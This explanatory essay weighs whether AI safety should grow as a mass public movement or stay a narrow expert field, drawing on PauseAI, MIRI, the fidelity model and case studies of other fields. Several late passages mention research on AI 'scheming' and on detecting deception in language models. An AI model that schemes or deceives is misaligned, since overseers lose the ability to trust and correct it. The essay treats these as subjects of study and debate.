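# Should AI safety grow as a public movement or a narrow scientific field?

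## The two strategies and the positions between them

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, above all the loss of human control over it. Much of the work concerns existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or that humanity permanently loses control over its future. A handful of researchers and philosophers started the field in the 2000s, and for most of its history few people outside technology and academia had heard of it. Since 2023, some people in the field have campaigned publicly, with marches, petitions and a bestselling book.

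People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about how AI safety should grow. Some want a large public movement that can press governments and companies to act. Others want a small field of experts who protect its accuracy and its standing with officials, and they expect a mass campaign to damage both.

### Field and movement

A scientific field admits people by competence. A researcher who wants to study how language models deceive their users has to persuade a hiring committee, a funder or a reviewer that the work is sound, and enthusiasm for the cause counts for little. Members write mainly for one another and for officials. They are supposed to settle disagreements by shared standards of evidence, such as by rerunning an experiment or finding a flaw in an argument. The field does well when its members understand more than before and when the people who build or regulate AI use the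 results.

A public movement consists of people who organise to press for shared demands through protest, lobbying, votes and campaigns. Anyone who backs the demands can join, whatever they know about machine learning. The movement addresses legislators, company executives and potential members. Its members mostly disagree about what to ask for and whom to ally with. Experiments can't resolve those disagreements, so leaders decide, members vote, or the losing side leaves. A movement succeeds when it changes a law or a company's policy. Short of that, it aims to become a constituency, a group of voters that politicians expect to reward or punish them over the issue.

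PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, shows how a public movement handles dissent differently from a scientific field. The group campaigns for a binding international treaty to pause the development of more powerful AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, which da Rui and Fournes wrote on the group's behalf in 2026, describes a federation of national chapters. Each chapter runs its own affairs but may not contradict a small set of founding documents, and the central team can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. In science, nobody can take away a researcher's right to call their work AI safety.

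Both descriptions are idealised, and AI safety has never been a very tidy scientific field. Long blog posts, closed-door meetings and money carry more weight in the field than mainstream media do, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy. So the field only partly meets some of the standards that the narrow strategy would protect.

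### Inside game and outside game

A second distinction is how people seek influence. People who play the inside game take jobs in AI companies and government, give expert advice and use private access to decision-makers. People who play the outside game put public pressure on companies and governments.

The inside game came first and has produced results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the safety requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading laboratories to test models. Inside the companies, safety researchers won computing power for alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Several of these gains proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the Biden order,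 and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Critics also suspect that safety staff improve companies' reputations without slowing development.

One example of the outside game is Michaël Trazzi's week on hunger strike in front of Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. Trazzi had attended a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that pressure on a company comes from "coming every day, by actually being annoying."

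The distinction between a field and a movement differs from the distinction between the inside game and the outside game. A lobbyist who briefs legislators in private plays the inside game without being a scientist, and a professor can play the outside game by signing an open letter. PauseAI plays both, since it marches and also held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026.

### How the choice arose

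For years, researchers, executives and a few officials deliberately kept discussion of AI safety mostly among themselves. According to Transformer, they feared that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The fear had some basis, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a warning that became a New York Times bestseller, also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

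AI safety turned to the public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote in TIME that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Meindertsma opened a Discord server, an online chat space, and PauseAI grew out of it.

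The first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew two people. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs PauseAI UK and told the story to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. In October 2023, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations in seven places across six countries. Another followed on 1 November at Bletchley Park, during the British government's AI Safety Summit there.

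MIRI's turn to the public matters because few people had done more to build the inside circle than Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and they had concluded that it was not enough on its own. According to Transformer, they and the circle around them had for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction. In 2025 the two published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares took it on tour. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and a month later Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco.

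### Recruiting, informing and mobilising

Calls to grow AI safety, or to keep it small, tend to conflate three choices: whom to recruit as researchers, whom to inform about the risk, and whom to mobilise to write letters, vote or protest. Careless recruiting can fill the field with weak research and waste the time of the few people able to supervise it. Careless communication can spread a garbled version of the idea, a danger that depends on how much of its content survives retelling. If organisers are careless, they can mobilise people behind a bad demand.

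Because the risks differ, someone can favour both a large public movement and a narrow scientific field. Da Rui and Fournes, for example, want large protests and leave the technical case to specialists. They consider the objection that a flood of clumsy letters from unskilled advocates will persuade nobody, and reply that the letters don't have to persuade. Expert briefers make the argument, while the letters show a legislator that voters care enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians take notice of a movement for its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person can supply the worthiness, and everyone else supplies the numbers, which doesn't require understanding neural networks. Someone who holds this view can consistently want AI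 safety laboratories to reject nineteen out of twenty applicants.

Other combinations exist. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that Akshyae Singh launched, trains video creators to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. This informs people on a large scale without committing anyone to recruit the viewers or march with them.

Considering the choices separately makes the debate clearer. The worry that newcomers will lower the quality of research, for instance, has little bearing on whether a retired teacher should write to an MP. But the choices affect one another because outsiders use the same name for all these activities. An official who has just watched a strange protest on the news may think less of the next researcher who asks for a meeting, and the researcher can't prevent that.

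### Who stands where

Anton Leicht, a writer and researcher on AI policy, takes the position furthest from the mass movement and opposes building any popular movement for AI safety. Leicht prefers narrower groups that represent their own constituency, such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation. Transformer reports that, in Leicht's view, the community's best assets are its credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Leicht concedes that the insider approach leaves a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everybody else, and admits having no solution for it.

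ControlAI, a campaign organisation with roots in Britain, combines inside work with public campaigning. Its staff brief legislators and promote policy proposals, and it also collects sign-ups from the public. It has done some of each from early on. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that, before the Bletchley summit, ControlAI was campaigning publicly in London and had polled the British public with YouGov, finding that 60% favoured a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Its head, Andrea Miotti, later argued in TIME for a global movement against superintelligence, and PauseAI recommended the essay to supporters in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* in November 2025.

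PauseAI has open membership and a single demand. Da Rui and Fournes admit that they would back a better measure than a pause if one appeared, but they argue that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". To describe PauseAI's place among other groups, they use four roles distinguished by Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements. Citizens make concern about a problem respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue from the margins, and change agents organise the citizens into a lasting force. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and counts ControlAI and MIRI as reformers, though that label fits their policy work better than it fits Soares's participation in a street protest. The rebels, on this account, are groups that build on general hostility to AI, and PauseAI wants to keep its distance from them.

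PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, calls it a big tent, open to people worried about jobs, children or extinction as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions.

Alex McCoy and John Sherman would also loosen the demand. McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the political advocacy group Humans First, expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy blames all these problems on a small set of executives and investors whom nobody holds to account, and thinks AI safety will have power only if it allies with people who already feel the effects. Sherman, a former television producer who heads the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Under this plan, a parent who joins out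 of concern about chatbots and children would not need to have heard of superintelligence, at least at first.

Some groups are broader still and don't focus on extinction. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invites "any and all organisations and individuals" with concerns about AI, and lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. PauseAI's British chapter has marched with Pull The Plug, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding general anti-AI sentiment.

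### How large the field and the movement are

The research field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked in technical research, and the rest in policy and other roles. The estimate is more than a year old, and the field has probably grown since.

The organised movement runs on much less money than its visibility suggests. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's spending at under $600,000 in the three years from 2023. With that money, the group established itself in over 15 countries and gained several thousand supporters, including volunteers. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, had reported raising more than $75 million, at least 125 times what PauseAI spent.

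Crowds have grown, most clearly in London. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on the march of 28 February 2026 past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 at the peak, while Pull The Plug, a co-organiser, claimed 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI and Pull The Plug were there in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people came with PauseAI, the group that campaigns on extinction.

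Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports around 1,000 protesters at PauseAI's rally on 21 November 2026. This figure is less reliable than February's because Mills gives neither a location nor a counting method. If it is right, attendance had roughly tripled in nine months, and a single rally had drawn about as many people as the whole field employed a year earlier. Mills also reports hundreds at a march on Downing Street on 5 December, which Pull The Plug organised with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion.

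San Francisco, where many of the companies are, has seen less protest. The March 2026 protest at which Soares spoke drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On 17 September, about two dozen gathered outside a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has suggested that turnouts are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

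Foot reported that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign that same September, within days of the researcher Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. If Mills's count is right, only a small fraction of that number came to the rally two months later.

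## Whether complex ideas survive a mass audience

When tens of thousands of people join a campaign within days, as they did with PauseAI UK's in September 2026, many of them know its ideas only from a headline, a short video or a slogan. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, argued years earlier about how much such newcomers understand and whether it matters. The movement shares many members with AI safety, and both sides of the AI safety debate still borrow from those arguments.

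### The fidelity model

Kerry Vaughan published the fidelity model in 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations. Fidelity is how much of an idea's content and nuance survives when people pass it on. A sentence whispered from person to person in the children's game of telephone comes out garbled, whereas a forwarded email arrives intact. Vaughan thought that ways of spreading effective altruism also differ in fidelity, usually because short formats force speakers to leave out some of its many connected parts. The audience then leaves with a similar but different idea.

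Vaughan judged a channel by four components. Breadth is how many ideas the channel has room for, and depth is how much nuance each idea can get. Environment is whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well.

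The main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Whether this is good advice depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, what else the person is good at, and what the job would lead to. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a 15-page journal article about the idea. When MacAskill and others explained it to reporters, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan accepted that the press reached far more people than the article, but concluded that CEA should generally prefer books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings to the mass media.

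Vaughan also linked low fidelity to dilution, the weakening of an idea as it spreads, until it differs little from what people already thought. Effective altruists call a cause high-impact if it is large, neglected and solvable and has strong evidence behind it. After enough retelling, the term might mean only that a cause has some evidence and a plausible plan. Similarly, "AI safety" could change from meaning the prevention of a loss of human control to meaning any precaution a software company takes. But Vaughan wasn't sure that dilution is a serious worry, and claimed only that low-fidelity messages would make it much worse if it is. Vaughan cited a handful of headlines as evidence and didn't measure what readers had understood.

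### Awareness and inclination

People who first hear a garbled version of an idea may not listen to a better one later. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) explains why with a model that places each person on two scales. Awareness is how much they know about a movement, and inclination is how favourable they are to it or would be if they knew more. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, mainly raises awareness. Advocacy, such as a persuasive newspaper column, reaches fewer people and mainly improves inclination.

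Publicity can win a group members now while reducing the number it can ever have. Suppose 200 people in a town would join a group if someone explained it to them properly. The group stages a stunt, and 100 of them see it. Thirty join at once, but 50 decide that the group is ridiculous and never listen to it again, so its largest possible membership falls from 200 to 150. If the group had spent the year giving talks instead, it might have gained only ten members, but it could still have recruited the other 190.

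Cotton-Barratt's own example is a movement that has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people, which is a month's growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That 1% is 10,000 people at full size, though the trade looks good at the current size, where it is only 100. Growing a month ahead of schedule would add a month's work from each of the 990,000 people who have yet to join, or about 81,000 person-years. But the movement would lose the work of 10,000 people for twenty years after growth stops, which is 200,000 person-years, more than twice as much.

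The result depends heavily on those twenty years. On the same numbers, the loss takes about eight years after growth stops to cancel out the gain. Anyone who expects the decisive choices about AI to come within a few years should therefore worry less about lost supporters. Cotton-Barratt agrees that awareness matters more when early work is worth much more than later work, but also advises particular care to avoid controversy where a movement needs political consensus. An international treaty needs a great deal of it. Nobody knows whether nearly everyone will eventually be persuaded about AI, as they were about lead in consumer products, or whether opinion will stay divided, as it has on abortion. Publicity is often the better choice in the first case, and advocacy in the second.

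In a foreword from November 2017, Cotton-Barratt conceded that the article had left out the disadvantages of size. Larger movements put more effort into communication and coordination, and some people can contribute far more than others. The ideal community might include as many as possible of the people who are very well placed to help, and few others. Its size would depend on the problem. Research on how models deceive their users seems to need a small community and writing to legislators a large one, which is one reason to decide separately whom to recruit and whom to mobilise.

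### What CEA does now

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still holds both models on paper. *Models of Community Building*, an undated page on its website, reaches the same conclusion as Vaughan, favouring local meetings and nuanced research over mass media. A footnote adds that people's inclination is hard to change, so CEA concentrates on informing those who are already well disposed.

CEA has moved a long way from this advice. Zach and Oscar, its chief executive and chief of staff, wrote in *Stewardship* in 2025 that the movement had under-invested in external communications and had "let critics define us and lost ground in public discourse". A year later, in *Building sustainable momentum*, they planned to develop spokespeople, pitch stories to the media and look for "breakthrough media moments". Newton Palmer, who leads CEA's marketing and communications, lists an Instagram account,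 paid marketing and a podcast among the team's projects. Vaughan would have approved of the podcast. Zach and Oscar admit that their efforts to improve the movement's reputation among outsiders had not yet produced meaningful results. The communications team had only three people at the end of 2025, against a target of seven, so it's hard to tell whether the approach has failed or has barely been tried.

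### Testing the argument on "pause AI"

Applied to AI safety, the argument from fidelity has four premises:

1. The ideas need nuance.
2. Mass channels remove the nuance.
3. The distorted version does harm.
4. Staying quiet avoids that harm.

If all four hold, advocates should avoid mass channels. "Pause AI" is a good test because it is about as short as a political message can be.

The slogan omits nearly everything that a treaty would have to specify: which systems to stop, for how long, who would check, and what would end the pause. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* records a 2023 discussion of this problem between Elmore, of PauseAI US, and Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Their host, jacobjacob, wanted to work out what to think of protests. Elmore argued that advocacy is less specific by design, because advocates push in a direction and leave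 the details to others, but that this doesn't make it less correct. Elmore also expected the audience to take away a more general message than the policy, that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution. Miles, who had carried a sign reading "Careful Now" at a protest, was less comfortable, and felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy while seeing at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

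I think Elmore is right about slogans for a reason that the earning-to-give example brings out.

The press stripped the nuance from that idea before it reached the people who had to act on it. A graduate who joined a bank after reading the headline might have made a mistake that the journal article would have prevented. Supporters of "pause AI", by contrast, leave the drafting of a treaty to officials and specialists, who can read the long version.

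A citizen needs to understand much less than a researcher. A researcher has to know why a model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous, because other people will build on the result. A citizen needs to know roughly what the danger is, who should act and what drawbacks a proposed measure would have. Citizens also need to know enough to recognise a measure that doesn't address the danger. A supporter who knows only the slogan "pause AI" might be satisfied by a law that pauses the sale of chatbots to children but doesn't restrict the training of more powerful models.

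Mass channels also differ in how much of an idea they leave out. A placard has room for almost nothing, but a long video can explain a technical argument. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen report in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) that when Abramovitch asked people to name AI safety YouTubers, nearly all of them thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of Miles's videos. People can also meet an idea more than once. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos himself, describes learning about AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, through a podcast interview, then the full text, then two videos, and understanding more each time. A short clip can start that process, but few viewers go further. Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views and brought in about 11,000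 followers, fewer than one for every hundred views.

Miles worried that "pause AI" could do harm because people would hear it as a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore replied that the slogan did mean pausing development and deployment until developers proved their systems safe. The misreading Miles feared was therefore close to what Elmore intended, and they disagreed about the policy at least as much as about the wording. Elmore's better point was that a slogan should stay safe when people misunderstand it. People can hear a message about alignment research as encouragement to build AI, whereas people who mishear "pause AI" still hear a call for delay. High fidelity doesn't rule out harm either. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a full-length book, the kind of channel Vaughan recommended, and it helped to inspire OpenAI.

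The premise about staying quiet is the weakest. In 2023 a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists to use social media accepted most of the fidelity model but rejected the conclusion that organisations should stay off these platforms. If a group has no official voice there, other people describe it instead, and newcomers meet an "almost you" that may put them off before they encounter the group itself.

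Years of caution with the press did not protect effective altruism from later bad publicity. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, though a fraud of that size would have made headlines whatever CEA had done. In November 2026 Netflix released an eight-part drama about the affair. Critics quoted in *Netflix's The Altruists wrongly depicts Bankman-Fried's crimes as a love story* (Roberts, 2026) say the series shifts the blame away from him. The same month, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

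Speaking up may not help much once a bad story has taken hold. Newton Palmer observes that critical posts spread further than favourable ones, and that one hostile thread has at times done better than all of that day's favourable posts combined. Correcting factual errors rarely changes the story. As a head of communications, Palmer has an obvious reason to blame the medium for slow progress, but the pattern suggests that a movement should explain itself before a scandal. Staying silent about AI risk is hardly an option now, since an open letter, street protests and a bestseller have already put the idea before the public. If researchers go quiet, journalists, companies and politicians will simplify it without them.

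### Measuring reach against fidelity

Abramovitch and Chen tried to put numbers on this trade-off. Both work with Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, and they wanted to compare video channels by what a donor gets for each dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

**views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message**

They divide the total by the cost, including the value of the creator's time. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence, resources or talent. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video gets an important message across compared with a minute of an average Miles video, so a video half as good scores 0.5. Alignment, which ranges from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. An evaluator who most wants viewers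 to change careers, and values "pause AI" half as much, would give a video about pausing 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's channel drew 31.6 million viewer minutes over about ten years at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave its audience a weight of 12, and the other two weights are 1 each, for a result of about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They put good channels at roughly 150 to 300. They estimated that a Super Bowl advert buys about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after weighting its mostly American audience at 3.

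Miles's channel does about four times as well as the advert before weighting and about sixteen times as well afterwards. The difference comes entirely from a judgement about whose attention matters. If Miles's audience had received the 4 that Abramovitch and Chen gave to viewers of Rational Animations, an animation channel, the result would have been 126, below their range for a good channel. Trazzi's YouTube channel got an overall weight of 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7, more than thirteen times higher. The basic data were also unreliable. Miles replied that the estimate had overstated the funding and left out popular videos made for another channel, and that the true figure was at least twelve times higher, though part of the gap arose because Abramovitch had counted unpaid time as a cost. Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to put in their own weights, which is sensible, but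 it means the formula mostly makes a donor's existing opinions explicit.

Trazzi's more basic objection is that people can watch a video without acting on it. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a ControlAI tool that takes 17 seconds. According to Trazzi, the video produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views but led to many fewer emails. Trazzi would therefore replace viewer minutes as a measure with views multiplied by successful requests for action per view.

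The comparison is rough, because Trazzi gives no email count for the larger video and the small channel's viewers may have been readier to act. Trazzi also concedes that counting actions would undervalue a video that leads to a career change years later. The right measure depends on the video's purpose. A video that asks a voter for 17 seconds of their time needs very little fidelity, but one meant to draw someone into research has to explain the problem well enough for them to start working on it.

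## What publicity does to scientific credibility and research quality

Critics of a mass movement claim that publicity leads other scientists to take AI safety less seriously, so the field loses recruits, funding and access to officials. They also claim that campaigning makes the field's own research worse. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because scientists can dismiss careful work or respect work that later proves unsound.

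### Cryonics, nanotechnology and bioethics

The main historical evidence on scientific credibility comes from Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, in which he looked for lessons for AI in the early years of other fields. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, published the report.

Two of the fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had hardly grown in decades. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Only about 250 people had undergone it since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would place atoms precisely enough to build almost anything.

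Muehlhauser noticed the same sequence in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and the press gave them plenty of attention. The advocates were also dismissive of the neighbouring sciences, cryobiology and chemistry. Scientists in those fields resented seeing unproven ideas get more coverage than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that the coverage had brought in funding. They responded by shutting the advocates out.

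Cryobiologists passed over colleagues with ties to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies and changed the bylaws to keep new ones from joining. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. These details come from a history by a cryonicist, who may not be a neutral witness. The US government also largely excluded Drexler when it set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, favouring more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

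Bioethics grew much faster. Foundations paid for research institutes, including the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. The Kennedy Institute opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser put the total cost at $10 million to $20 million. By the time American courts and government commissions took up medical ethics, bioethicists had done enough work to be seen as the experts. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did.

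The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the Kennedy Institute also made television programmes and bioethicists annoyed plenty of doctors, who thought medical training was qualification enough. The bioethicists won anyway, in part because the American Medical Association had done almost no work on the subject. Their success therefore supports having scholarship ready when officials look for it, not avoiding publicity.

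Muehlhauser was cautious too. He called the accounts of cryonics and nanotechnology rough impressions and doubted whether the hostility had made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small simply because nobody had shown that their central ideas would work.

### How far the comparison fits AI safety

AI safety had a poor reputation among academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares the feeling to being suspicious of someone trying to recruit you to their religion. But much of this distrust built up while the field was avoiding the public, so mass campaigning can't have been the original cause.

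AI safety now has backing that cryonics never had. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chairs an international scientific assessment of AI risks. Britain's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat for the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included the Royal Society, RAND, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Machine-learning researchers who dismiss AI safety now have to disagree with some very eminent colleagues, whereas chemists could ignore Drexler without consequence.

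Ordinary machine-learning researchers were becoming more sympathetic to AI safety before the protests began. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68% of them wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey from 2016. The figure may have risen partly because the two surveys defined safety differently. No comparable survey seems to have tracked this opinion through the years of open letters and protests, so it is unclear whether they raised or lowered the field's standing.

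Muehlhauser's point about dismissing neighbouring fields fits AI safety better. Its nearest neighbour is AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. Many people in AI ethics think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from those harms, and some in AI safety have dismissed them as trivial compared with extinction.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They sorted 6,442 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, by whether they used safety or ethics keywords, and then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. There was some mixing, since about half the authors with at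 least two papers had used keywords from both lists. The figures do not show that publicity caused the split.

A campaign about extinction could widen the gap between what the public thinks AI safety is and what its researchers study. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. To show how broad the field is, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and analysed 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. They sorted the risks into eight types, and the most common concern was noisy or unusual data.

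The review's method favoured that result. Its search terms included "robust", which brings in a great deal of ordinary engineering, and it left out the online forums where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review therefore shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show what share of the research this is. The three drawbacks are arguments that the review didn't test.

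### How campaigning could make research worse

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in an online debate over pausing AI that AI safety had benefited from its focus on a technical problem, because people do their best research when the problem fascinates them. Ngo thought pause advocacy might replace that curiosity with a political struggle, in which safety researchers worry about what paying for ChatGPT signals. Ngo asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who were boycotting computers.

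Ngo also wanted AI development to slow down, and asked campaigners to consider the culture they were creating rather than to stop campaigning. Critics replied that the story could just as easily be reversed, with researchers enjoying themselves, making progress too slowly and drawing talented people into AI companies, while campaigners win laws and funding as environmentalists did. Ngo admitted to caricaturing both futures, and disclosed working at OpenAI only after a reader asked for a disclosure.

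Campaigning can harm research most directly by taking people away from it. In September 2026, as public interest surged, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, urged people who work in AI safety to put all their energy into briefing politicians and journalists for a period of days, not months, in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*. If all of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the field had done so for a week, they would have lost about twelve person-years of research. That would be a small loss if it secured a treaty, but a large one if the same call came every few months. Nobody has counted how many people followed the call.

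Public attention also draws people into the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it's now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. ChatGPT probably accounts for much of the rise. With so many applicants, experienced supervisors are likely to be scarcer than beginners, so the field loses much more when a senior researcher leaves to campaign than when a rejected applicant does.

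Campaigning might also teach researchers to judge a finding by whom it helps. A reliable way to detect deception inside a language model, for example, would be awkward for people who want a pause, because companies could cite it as a reason to carry on. Ngo compared this danger to the way some environmentalists oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the "real problem". One reader answered that the field can accept whatever activists get right and reject the rest. That is good advice, but it's harder to follow for researchers whose employers depend on donors who expect a particular answer.

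Companies already apply this kind of pressure in the other direction. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Public alarm may make this worse, since a frightening result does a company more harm when voters are paying attention.

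A movement can also penalise dissent, though this has happened to some extent in AI safety without one. After three people left one organisation for a new AI startup, a forum user, casebash, wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that groups which forecast AI progress or test models should be more careful about whom they hire. The same post says such groups need diverse viewpoints to counter bias, but an employer who followed the hiring advice would probably hire fewer people who doubt the danger.

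These claims are all plausible, but no quantitative evidence supports them. No study seems to have compared how often results hold up in AI safety research from before and after 2023, or in work by researchers who campaign and by those who don't.

### What a closed field loses

People inside the field have complained more about its isolation than about its publicity. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made, in interviews for the research non-profit FAR AI. Nine said the community had relied too much on theoretical argument, and eight said it was too insular. Only three thought it was a mistake to advocate a pause, and three thought the field had wrongly neglected public outreach and policy.

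McLean warns readers not to rely heavily on the counts. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI took part. Not every topic came up in every interview, so each count is a minimum. The interviews ended in February 2024, before most of the larger protests.

The two most common complaints are that much of the field's work appeared only on its own forums and that outside experts rarely checked it. Alex Turner, one of the interviewees, gave as an example the claim in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that an AI trained with rewards will inevitably try to maximise the reward itself. Turner considers this wrong as a general law, though particular systems may behave that way. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists because they had no highly capable general models to experiment on. Such models now exist, so that defence does not apply to current work.

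*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examined how the community sustains itself, looking at its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It concluded that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the forums through a campus reading group, choose a job at an AI company because of them, and then spend evenings reading the safety papers posted there. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed added that members feel such urgency that they build on one another's unreviewed posts very quickly. A mistake could spread this way. The study doesn't establish that the community's main conclusions are mistaken.

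A paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with studies from about fifty years ago that credited apes with language. The ape researchers saw what they hoped to see. These critics of scheming research fear that safety researchers will over-interpret a model's odd behaviour in the same way, since many of them know one another and expect AI to turn dangerous. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

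A field that admits only one kind of expert can also miss what outsiders would notice. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give the example of car engineers who designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, which left women far more likely to die in crashes. This example supports admitting more disciplines, which a field can do without becoming a public movement.

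### Safety research as cover for the race

Doing safety work inside AI companies also carries a risk to credibility. Critics say that companies' safety teams help justify the race to build more powerful systems. In their account, a company warns that AI could be catastrophic, presents its safety research as proof that it is the responsible developer, and concludes that it should build the technology before someone reckless does. Transformer calls this safety-washing. The research may be used this way even if it is sound.

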